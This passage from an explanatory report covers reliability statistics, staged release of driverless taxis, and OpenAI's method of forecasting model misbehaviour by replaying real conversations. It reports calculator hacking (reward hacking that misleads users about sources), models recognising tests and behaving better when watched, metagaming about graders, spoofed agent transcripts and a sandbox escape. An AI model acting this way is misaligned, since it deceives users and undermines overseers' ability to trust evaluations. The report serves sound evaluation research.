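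Outside investigators help, but the company usually decides what they can see. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, took no payment for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI set the dates it covered, and earlier incidents from training were out of scope. Redwood Research, which also investigated, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts from an event in which about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Even complete logs can mislead, since 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period in which its own incidents occurred, which should make it easier to find cases the company missed.

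## Staged release and the evidence needed for rare failures

A company that searches its transcripts and finds no misconduct can't conclude that its model never misbehaves, because a rare failure may be missing from the runs it searched. Testing any product before release has the same limitation. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record. For driverless cars, showing that this rate is low enough takes so much driving that developers have to gather much of the evidence on public roads. They limit the danger by expanding use in stages.

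### The 3/n rule

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is:

chance of a clean record = (1 − p)ⁿ

A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 trials without a single failure. To find out which failure rates a clean record rules out, testers look for the rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

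(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the rate above which a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero.

The bank's red teamers made 200 attacks on the drafting assistant, and none succeeded. That result is still compatible with a success rate of up to 3/200, or 1.5%. Even this limit is optimistic, because launderers choose which attacks to try. One success would have raised the limit to about 4.7/200, or 2.4%, and two would have raised it to about 6.3/200, or 3.2%.

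### How many miles a driverless car needs

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car's rate is no higher, its developer would need:

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

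A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Less serious events are more common, so testing for them takes much less driving. The same calculation gives 3.9 million miles without a reported injury and 1.6 million without a reported crash.

Real self-driving cars will have some failures, and most people want to know whether they are better than human drivers, not just whether they are no worse. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if a car's true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, a developer would have to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating this with 95% confidence. For a 5% improvement, the distance is 215 billion miles. The human rate also changes over time, and has fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

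Driverless Future says that statistical mistakes make the argument untenable in its usual form. One real weakness of the argument is that it treats deaths as separate events, although a single crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes instead of deaths would change the figures somewhat, but a developer would still need hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

A stronger objection is that the calculation ignores what engineers know about a car before it drives its first mile. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to existing confidence. In an example with invented numbers, engineers are 90% sure that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and the only other possibility they consider is twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death,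 the chance that the car has the higher rate falls from 10% to about 1.4%. If they had started out only 50% sure, it would still be 11%. The researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove this way, because the answer depends so heavily on the engineers' initial confidence. That confidence has to come from design reviews, simulation and other tests, and outsiders may not share it.

### What breaks the rule

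The 3/n rule assumes that every trial tests the same system. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Even at that pace, driving 275 million miles on one software version would take more than 16 months. Earlier miles can still be useful after an update, since a new passenger display, for example, probably won't affect braking. But a developer who counts all the old miles assumes that the update introduced no new fault, which is one of the things the evidence should establish.

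The driving conditions also have to stay the same. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Thomas (2016) replied to a colleague's summary of the RAND figures that they hold only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. A million miles on wide streets in Phoenix are weak evidence of safety in Boston in February. The new city changes p(s) in the formula for the gap between test and deployment, and the Phoenix record may contain no examples of the situations that matter most.

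Trials that resemble one another count for less than their number suggests. For trials in groups of m, statisticians use a rough correction:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group, from 0 for unrelated trials to 1 for copies. Suppose the bank had made its 600 test cases from 20 originals with 30 variants each, and the correlation was 0.5. The effective number of cases would be about 39. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be nearly 8%, compared with 0.5% for 600 independent cases. Cars that pass the same junction every day also produce correlated trials. They share software too, so roadworks that confuse one car may confuse every other car that arrives that morning.

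### Widening exposure in stages

Kalra and Paddock conclude that some uncertainty will remain when driverless cars go on sale, and they recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Developers already work in a roughly similar way. El Español reports that when Waymo enters a city, human drivers first map it and specialists run tests before commercial service begins.

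A full sequence for a driverless taxi could have five stages, usually after simulator tests like those of the SMIRK brake:

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it leaves unknown | Reason to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed course | How the car handles staged hazards, such as a dummy stepping into the road | Situations that nobody staged | The car fails a scenario that an earlier version passed |
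| Shadow running | Where the software and a human driver disagree in real traffic | How other people would have reacted to the software's choice | The software proposes a dangerous action in ordinary conditions |
| Supervised use | How the car's own actions turn out | What would have happened if the supervisor had not taken over | A supervisor has to prevent a collision, or reacts too late |
| Limited operational design domain, no supervisor | How the service copes with passengers, police and roadworks in one area | Other areas and weather, and very rare harms | The car causes a serious injury, fails in a new way or leaves its domain |
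| Full service | Rare failures, and faults that affect many cars at once | The effect of the next update or the next city | Any of the above, or a crash rate above the agreed limit |

Shadow running means running a system on live inputs without letting its outputs take effect. In a car, for example, a person drives while the software receives live camera and radar data and computes what it would do. Engineers then study where the software and the driver disagree. This is an inexpensive way to collect unusual situations without adding danger, but it is less informative after the first disagreement. If the software would have braked and the driver didn't, the data from then on reflect the driver's choice, so they don't show what would have happened if the car had braked.

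Hospitals can use the same method. Tuttle and colleagues hid the sepsis alarm's scores from staff, so the alerts couldn't change the treatment the researchers used to judge them. This also meant the researchers learned nothing about how nurses would respond to the alerts.

When a supervisor takes over, engineers have to estimate what the car would have done otherwise, and the estimate usually depends on a simulation. Supervisors may also pay less attention as the car improves, so a supervisor's late reaction should count as a failure of the supervised stage even if no harm resulted.

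The 3/n rule gives some guidance on how fast to expand. If n trials pass without a failure and the next stage has k times as many, the plausible number of failures in it is up to:

(3/n) × k × n = 3k

Doubling the exposure after a clean stage could therefore bring up to six failures, while a hundredfold increase could bring 300. Three hundred scratched bumpers may be tolerable, but if the failure is a death, the developer needs other evidence before expanding at all.

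Operators should write down the reasons for scaling back a release before each stage begins, because it is easy to explain events away after they happen. Limits on the crash rate are not enough. Suppose human drivers would have four injury crashes over the distance of a pilot, and the operator agrees to stop at nine. A car as safe as a human driver would reach nine only about 2% of the time, so false alarms would be rare. But a car twice as dangerous would reach nine only about 41% of the time, so most such pilots would finish without triggering the limit. Most of the reasons in the table are therefore single events. The response can also be limited, for example by withdrawing from one type of road while the rest of the service continues.

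### Crash rates of driverless taxis

The largest public record comes from Waymo. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. By Waymo's own analysis, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. They had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95%. Both comparisons count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

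The reductions differ by type of crash. Waymo cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. For rear-end crashes, the numbers were 88 and 169. The pattern has held as the fleet has grown. Waymo's earlier paper, covering 56.7 million miles, found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections than expected for human drivers. The latest figures are 93% and 96%.

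The human figures are estimates. Waymo starts from police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same cities, then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the count of human injury crashes upward, because about 32% of them are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

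Empty cars also complicate the comparison, since nobody inside them can be hurt. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. If that were true of the whole record, dividing every injury crash by occupied miles only would roughly double Waymo's rate to 1.3, which is still about a third of the human figure.

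In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the US car insurers' research institute, published an independent comparison of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles in the same places and years (Carrier Management, 2026). The study used crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's analysis.

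The results for individual cities agree much less well:

| City | Injury crashes, Waymo's analysis | Police-reportable crashes, IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 65% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 90% lower | 35% lower |
| Austin | 84% lower | 4% higher |

San Francisco is Waymo's best city in one analysis and among its worst in the other. The analyses cover different years and count different crashes, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the IIHS figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes people report. The sample for Austin was small. A city council should therefore not rely on the overall 68% or 82% to predict results on its own streets.

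Some critics also object to the comparison with human drivers. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), they argue that Waymo's new cars are compared with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result mostly reflects automatic emergency braking. The criticism is fair if the claim is that the software drives better than an attentive person in a new car. It matters less to pedestrians, who share the road with old cars and distracted drivers too.

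Neither analysis settles the question of deaths. Waymo has driven close to the required 275 million miles, but that requirement assumes no deaths, and the Arizona Daily Star's *Data* describes at least one. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and that assumes the software and the roads stayed the same throughout. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

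### The pause on freeways

In May 2026, Waymo suspended its freeway passenger service in Phoenix and other cities, saying it needed to fix how its cars operated around freeway construction sites. The Arizona Daily Star found no crashes around such sites in Phoenix in the federal data.

Crash rates would not have revealed the problem. There were no Phoenix crashes to count, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so its 82% reduction provides no evidence about freeway driving. Construction sites also combine things that are hard to stage in advance, such as moved lanes, temporary signs and workers close to fast traffic, and their layout can change overnight.

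Waymo shrank the operational design domain while it worked on the software. This was a good step back because it removed the danger without waiting for an injury and let the cars keep working on other roads. Before restoring the service, an operator in this position should repeat the earlier stages for construction sites. It could replay recorded sites through the new software, rebuild a few on a closed course, and then send out cars with supervisors. Miles driven before the change would be weak evidence, since the company had judged the old software inadequate at these sites.

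### What each kind of driving data measures

Companies and reporters often treat whatever driving data are public as a safety ranking. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* why three common sources can't be used interchangeably.

Disengagement reports record when a car under test in California left automated mode, for example because the test driver took over. Each report covers one company's testing, and a company that tests on difficult streets with cautious drivers will report more disengagements than one that circles a quiet suburb, even if its software is better. The reports historically left out testing in simulation, on private roads and in other states. California has since changed its reporting rules, so a trend across the years may partly reflect that change.

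Crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, record harm more directly. But they don't include miles driven, and Lin and colleagues note that early reports may be incomplete and that several can describe the same crash. Infobae reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 797 crashes in six months, but the federal definition of a crash includes any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. The reports are still useful for finding new kinds of failure, because one good description is enough to identify each kind.

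Mileage comparisons divide crashes by distance and compare the rate with that of human drivers. Lin and colleagues consider them the strongest of the three for comparing safety, but only for roads and conditions that both sides share. But the operator usually holds the best data and has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues don't want to exclude operators, because outsiders often can't do the analysis without them. They propose that evaluators state in advance what they are claiming, which events and miles they will count, and who controls the data.

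Their position paper reports no new crash rates, and its example of a mileage comparison is an early Waymo study of only 7.14 million miles. The IIHS study partly meets their call for independent replication, but it depended on reports that operators submit, and its researchers had to classify crashes from written descriptions. *Rise of the machines*, the study's paper, calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey said in a statement quoted by CBT News that the present system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Without better data, regulators could miss a gradual decline in safety even if the early results were right.

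### General-purpose robots

Driving is varied, but it is a single job, whereas the robots that Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) consider in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* might cook dinner, repair a car and care for a sick relative. Many of the dangers depend on context. A blanket left on a chair is harmless, but one left on a space heater can start a fire. Bleach and ammonia are both ordinary cleaning products, but mixing them produces toxic gas. Sinha and colleagues argue that nobody can list all such hazards, so a robot maker can't draw up a complete set of scenarios to test on a closed course.

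The 3/n rule still works for a defined task. If a robot cooks 3,000 dinners without a dangerous mistake, the upper limit is one in 1,000 for similar dinners in similar kitchens. At that rate, a million robots each cooking once a day could still make 1,000 dangerous mistakes daily. The record would not show how safely the robot repairs cars. There is also no obvious equivalent of the mile or the human crash rate, because nobody counts how often people mix the wrong cleaning products per hour of housework.

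Some stages of release transfer to robots better than others. A maker can restrict a robot to a few tasks and rooms, then add more as evidence accumulates, though each restriction removes some of the versatility customers pay for. Shadow running is possible when a person controls the robot remotely and the software only proposes actions. Supervision is less reliable, because the harm may come long after the mistake. A supervisor who sees the robot put the blanket down may leave before the blanket catches fire.

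Real trials are also slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so Sinha and colleagues expect safety cases to rely heavily on simulation and other offline tests, combined with a limited number of real ones. One simple way to combine them is to run some tasks in both settings and correct the simulated result:

estimated failure rate = rate in all simulated trials + (real rate − simulated rate) in the paired trials

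If a robot fails 2% of 10,000 simulated tasks, and in 200 paired tasks it fails 2% in simulation and 5% in reality, the estimated real failure rate is 5%. This method works for failures common enough to appear in 200 real trials. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 tasks, the paired trials will almost certainly contain no example of it, and the estimate depends on whether the simulator's designers thought to include it.

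Sinha and colleagues also want evaluation to continue after release, as it does for driverless cars, with separate measures for failures of different severity. Robot makers would have to record how many tasks of each kind their machines attempt, as well as the accidents. Otherwise, when the first serious incident happens, regulators will again be unable to calculate an accident rate.

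## Predicting failure rates by replaying real conversations

OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will misbehave by giving it past conversations before release, a method it calls deployment simulation. The developer of a popular chatbot has millions of past conversations to use, whereas the maker of a household robot has few past tasks from which to estimate a failure rate. OpenAI announced the method on 16 June 2026 and published a revised version of the paper in July.

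The forecasts are rates, such as 20 faults per 100,000 answers, so OpenAI can compare them with the actual rates after release. So far, the method has usually been right about the direction of large changes, but overall it has done no better than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one.

### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

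1. The team draws a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. It cuts each one off after a message from the user and keeps everything up to that point.
2. The new model writes the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the team's list.
4. The team adds any important new faults to the list and freezes a grader for each one. A grader is a language model with written instructions for recognising a fault. The share of answers it flags becomes the forecast.
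5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

Suppose somebody asked ChatGPT three questions about a medicine. The new model receives the first two questions, the old model's answers to them and the third question. Its reply goes to the graders, and the user never sees it. The graders are frozen because a team that could adjust them later might, even unintentionally, bring the outcomes closer to the forecasts.

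This method uses real conversations to estimate p(s), the share of uses in which each situation arises, in the formula for the gap between test and deployment. The test will therefore include any situation that is common enough, even if no tester thought of it. But the method replays only one answer per conversation, so it can't show how the conversation would have continued with the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

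### Forecasts for the GPT-5 series

The team used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tested forecasts for the last three models. The graders looked for 20 faults. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hateful or sexual material, and most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task.

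One test compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. Among the 13 comparable cases where the real rate of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

This is encouraging, but the difference is less impressive than it looks. The difficult prompts missed six cases, but three of those were extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0% on the prompts, so they gave no forecast. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. Where the real rate changed by less than 1.5 times, the difficult prompts were right in 9 of 14 cases and the simulation in 8. The difficult prompts are also a weak standard for a forecasting method to beat, since OpenAI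 says in GPT-5.4's system card, its safety report on the model, that error rates on them don't represent average traffic.

Only four of the 13 cases behind the 92% figure come from GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right. The other nine come from older releases whose outcomes were already available. A forum post with the same title as the paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, mistakenly attributes the 92% to the GPT-5.4 study.

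The team also measured how close the forecast rates were, using:

error factor = larger rate / smaller rate

A forecast of 10 has an error factor of 2 whether the true rate is 5 or 20. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error factor of 1.5. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much worse, as these examples show (rates per 100,000 answers):

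| Fault | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

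The method did best in the first row, where it would have warned OpenAI that a common kind of dishonesty was about to triple. The fourth row is more worrying, because encouraging dependence can harm vulnerable users and the forecast showed no sign that it would more than double. That fault isn't among the 13 cases because the difficult prompts don't cover it. Across all 20 faults, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of large changes 84% of the time.

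### The hypothesis that failed

Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, the team preregistered three hypotheses, which means that it recorded them and the rules for judging them in advance. The main one was that deployment simulation would forecast rates better than the assumption of no change from GPT-5.2. For each fault, the team used this score:

score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

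Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real answers checked, and K is the number of those with the fault. A lower score is better because it means the real count was less surprising given the forecast.

The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average was slightly worse, so the result didn't support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). Common faults affect this average most. The biggest loss came from invented facts, where the no-change assumption was much closer, and a gain of almost the same size came from misstated tool results. Without invented facts, the simulation would have had the better average. Its advantage over the no-change assumption, which requires no simulation, therefore depends on a few faults, though the result doesn't show that the method is useless.

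Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better when behaviour changed. It beat the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. But nobody knows before release which faults will change that much, and choosing them afterwards selects the cases in which the no-change assumption is bound to be wrong. The comparison is fair only for judging whether the method can warn of large changes.

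The second hypothesis, that the simulation would be more accurate than rates estimated from the difficult prompts, got some support, as the simulation was better for 6 of 9 faults (p = 0.047). However, the team had corrected an error in the competing estimates after seeing the outcomes, and says this result should not count as confirmation.

OpenAI's announcement calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered, which is true but incomplete. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Registering before looking protects against adjusting forecasts to fit the results, but the April forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either alternative.

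### Calculator hacking and the largest miss

In calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The answer may well be right, but the user is misled about where it came from. This is a kind of reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers intended.

This fault was the only significant new misbehaviour the team knows of in ChatGPT conversations from this period. When the team later simulated GPT-5.1's release with older conversations, the automated audit found it. OpenAI could therefore have discovered the fault before users encountered it, though this is only one success, and the fault was fairly common.

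The forecast for GPT-5.4 was the least accurate. The simulation put the rate at 1.7 per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, which is 21 times higher. Anyone relying on the forecast would have expected the fault to nearly disappear, but it became three times as common as under GPT-5.2.

Such an error has two possible sources. Users may have different conversations with the new model, or the test environment may not behave like the real product. To separate them, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after the release. The conversations then match, so any remaining difference from the real rate must come from the environment (apart from chance). The two errors multiply:

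real rate / forecast = (real rate / replay of own conversations) × (replay of own conversations / forecast)

For calculator hacking, the left side is about 21. Williams and colleagues report that the difference in conversations alone would have produced an error factor of at most about 2.5 for any fault. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8. Even when GPT-5.4 received its own users' conversations, it produced the fault at most about 4 times per 100,000 answers in the test setup, compared with 35 in the product.

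The team suspects that its largest errors arose because it generated the test answers with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch it says it has since fixed. It doesn't explain the error for calculator hacking, but calculator hacking depends on a browser tool, so a difference in how the tool worked is a plausible cause. If the team is right, its forecasts for the next few releases should be more accurate.

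Changes in the conversations still affect failure rates. For a typical fault, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI was also changing ChatGPT's hidden instructions during those weeks. The team now thinks it should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would bring no common new misbehaviour, and an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. The team calculates that this rules out new types more common than about one in 35,000 answers. The 3/n rule would give a lower limit, about one in 233,000, but only if testers notice a fault the first time it occurs. The team assumed that it would reliably notice a fault only after ten examples, and even this weaker assumption is largely untested.

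### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The measured failure rate is then a mixture:

measured rate = a × f₁ + (1 − a) × f₂

Here a is the share of cases the model takes for tests, f₁ is its failure rate in those cases and f₂ is its failure rate in the others. Suppose a hypothetical model misbehaves in 0.1% of the cases it takes for tests and in 10% of the others. If it recognises 99% of test cases, its measured failure rate is 0.2%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in use is 9.5%, nearly 50 times higher. Adding more test cases of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise but no closer to the rate in use.

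Williams and colleagues looked for awareness of being tested in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. They gave finished transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for statements that somebody was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Finally, they searched for "metagaming", any reasoning about graders or oversight outside the task.

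| Material | Labelled as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test in its reasoning | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

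Scheming here means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Replayed conversations closely resemble real ones on all three measures, while the ordinary tests are easy to recognise, often from their format. Clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

The first column shows that a model can find the clues when asked to look for them, but it may not notice them unprompted or act on them. The second column is closer to what matters, but its most striking figure, for scheming, comes mainly from one test. That row combines 15 tests, and one about sabotaging a safety evaluation supplied around 6,000 of the 10,000 samples. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in 44% of the samples from that test, and never in eight of the other tests. The team could also detect awareness only when the model wrote it down.

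In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports that such reasoning can grow unintentionally. While OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, mentions of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples, although that training included no alignment tasks. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, later training cut misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7% and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well or had stopped writing down its thoughts about being watched.

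Uncertainty about whether a model recognised a test can undermine a good safety result. OpenAI reports that a training method reduced o3's covert rule-breaking in tests from 13% to 0.4%, but warns that the model's improved ability to recognise tests may have affected the result. More recently, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found higher evaluation awareness in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship. Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that low misbehaviour rates in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment.

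Replaying real conversations avoids most of the clues that a model is being tested, but only for situations that users have already created. Few ordinary conversations give a chatbot the chance to sabotage a safety evaluation, so testers still have to stage that situation. GPT-5.2 recognised the test most often in these staged cases.

### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because one programming task can involve hundreds of commands, each depending on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model run those commands on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, as the agent incidents of 2026 showed.

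OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model imitate the tools. When the new model issues a command, the second model writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. The team tried this with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, its programming agent. It improved the imitation by supplying four kinds of information:

- the original run, so that an identical command can get the identical response, including any error message
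- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which the second model can safely run many commands
- a database of real commands and responses from other tasks
- read-only access to network services

The team then showed another model a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. Without the extra information, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the imitator and the judge were both versions of GPT-5.4, so they may miss the same flaws. The original run is also a less useful guide when the new model takes a very different approach.

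A realistic simulation may still make inaccurate forecasts. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, the misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones, which suggests that the environment was reasonably faithful. For GPT-5.5, the simulation predicted more misbehaviour in most categories, but they don't report how those predictions compared with the model's later behaviour.

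OpenAI has continued to use the method. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks produced about half as many high-severity flags for Astra as for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may behave better, or its problems may be harder to detect. OpenAI says Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, and a grader that relies on a model's written reasoning will raise fewer flags if that reasoning reveals less.

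### A version with public conversations

Outsiders can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so OpenAI tested a public substitute called WildChat. It contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 between older OpenAI models and people who got free access and agreed to have their conversations published. OpenAI replayed 100,000 of them with each of three GPT-5 models.

Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would do better on a given fault 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They are useful for roughly ranking faults, but would be of little help to a regulator checking whether a rate had risen by half.

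External testers usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. When the team hid it from the graders, the average error factor for dishonesty and similar faults rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, included two more models and got 3.6 and 4.0. Hiding the chain of thought raised the error factor by more than the average for some faults, and roughly tripled it for concealed uncertainty.

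The results were weakest for six faults linked to agents, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll say the errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.6 for dishonesty and similar faults, since six of the eight faults in that average belong to the agent group. Sheahan and Carroll probably calculated the two figures differently. Larger errors for agent faults are still plausible, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

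Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Eleven of these models also appear in a published ranking based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging alignment tests, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know whether both methods measure a model's tendency to cause serious harm or mostly reflect ordinary faults such as inventing facts. They also admit that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. The ranking barely changed when they used o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

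### Limits of the forecasts

The ChatGPT forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. They exclude ChatGPT Enterprise customers, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may well choose temporary chats for the topics on which a bad answer would do the most harm.

A bank that sends case files to an assistant through the API is also outside the sample, but it could apply the method itself. Before switching to a new model, it could replay last year's 5,000 case files and check the new drafts for serious errors. If it found none, the upper limit on the rate of serious errors for similar files would be 0.06% by the 3/n rule.

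Past conversations are also a poor guide when a new model can do new things. For example, testers could hardly have foreseen the long-horizon model's escape from its sandbox from conversations with earlier models. OpenAI used the method again for GPT-5.5 and warned in the model's system card that the forecasts reflect one point in time.

The graders are a less obvious problem. GPT-5 graded the answers of its own successors, and the same graders produced both the forecasts and the outcomes. If a grader misses half of all cases of emotional manipulation, it might flag 40 per 100,000 answers both in the simulation and in real use. The forecast would then look perfect, even though the true rate was 80 per 100,000. The comparison after release therefore tests whether OpenAI can predict what its graders will flag. To find out whether the graders flag the right answers, people would have to check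 a sample that includes answers no grader flagged.

Severe failures are often too rare for this method to measure. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. If questions about poisons made up 0.1% of traffic but half of the sample, each failure among them would count as 1/500 of a failure in the overall rate. This works only if the testers know which kinds of conversation are risky, so OpenAI presents the simulation as an addition to red teaming and other targeted tests.

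OpenAI supplied the conversations, the models, the graders and the analysis. Its team deserves credit for publishing a failed hypothesis and for correcting a copying error that had favoured its method. An outsider can repeat the WildChat replays, but can't compare them with real use without OpenAI's data. OpenAI could let an independent auditor choose the sample and write the graders, then run both halves of the comparison on its own computers, so no private conversation would have to leave the company.

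## Judging how mature a method is

OpenAI has tried its replay method on several real releases, while SMIRK's monitor for unfamiliar inputs has run only in a driving simulator. Engineers describe such differences with readiness levels, which rank how far a technology has been proved, from basic principle to routine operation. A level can keep a hospital or carmaker from mistaking a promising experiment for a finished product. But it mainly records where a technology was tested, so a poor technology can still reach a high level.

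### NASA's nine levels

NASA devised its technology readiness levels in 1974 to compare technologies proposed for the space programme. The US military, the European Space Agency and the European Union later adopted the scale, which has had nine levels since the 1990s:

| Level | What engineers have shown | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principles | On paper |
| 2 | A concept for using them | On paper |
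| 3 | The key function works, by analysis and experiment | Laboratory |
| 4 | A component works | Laboratory |
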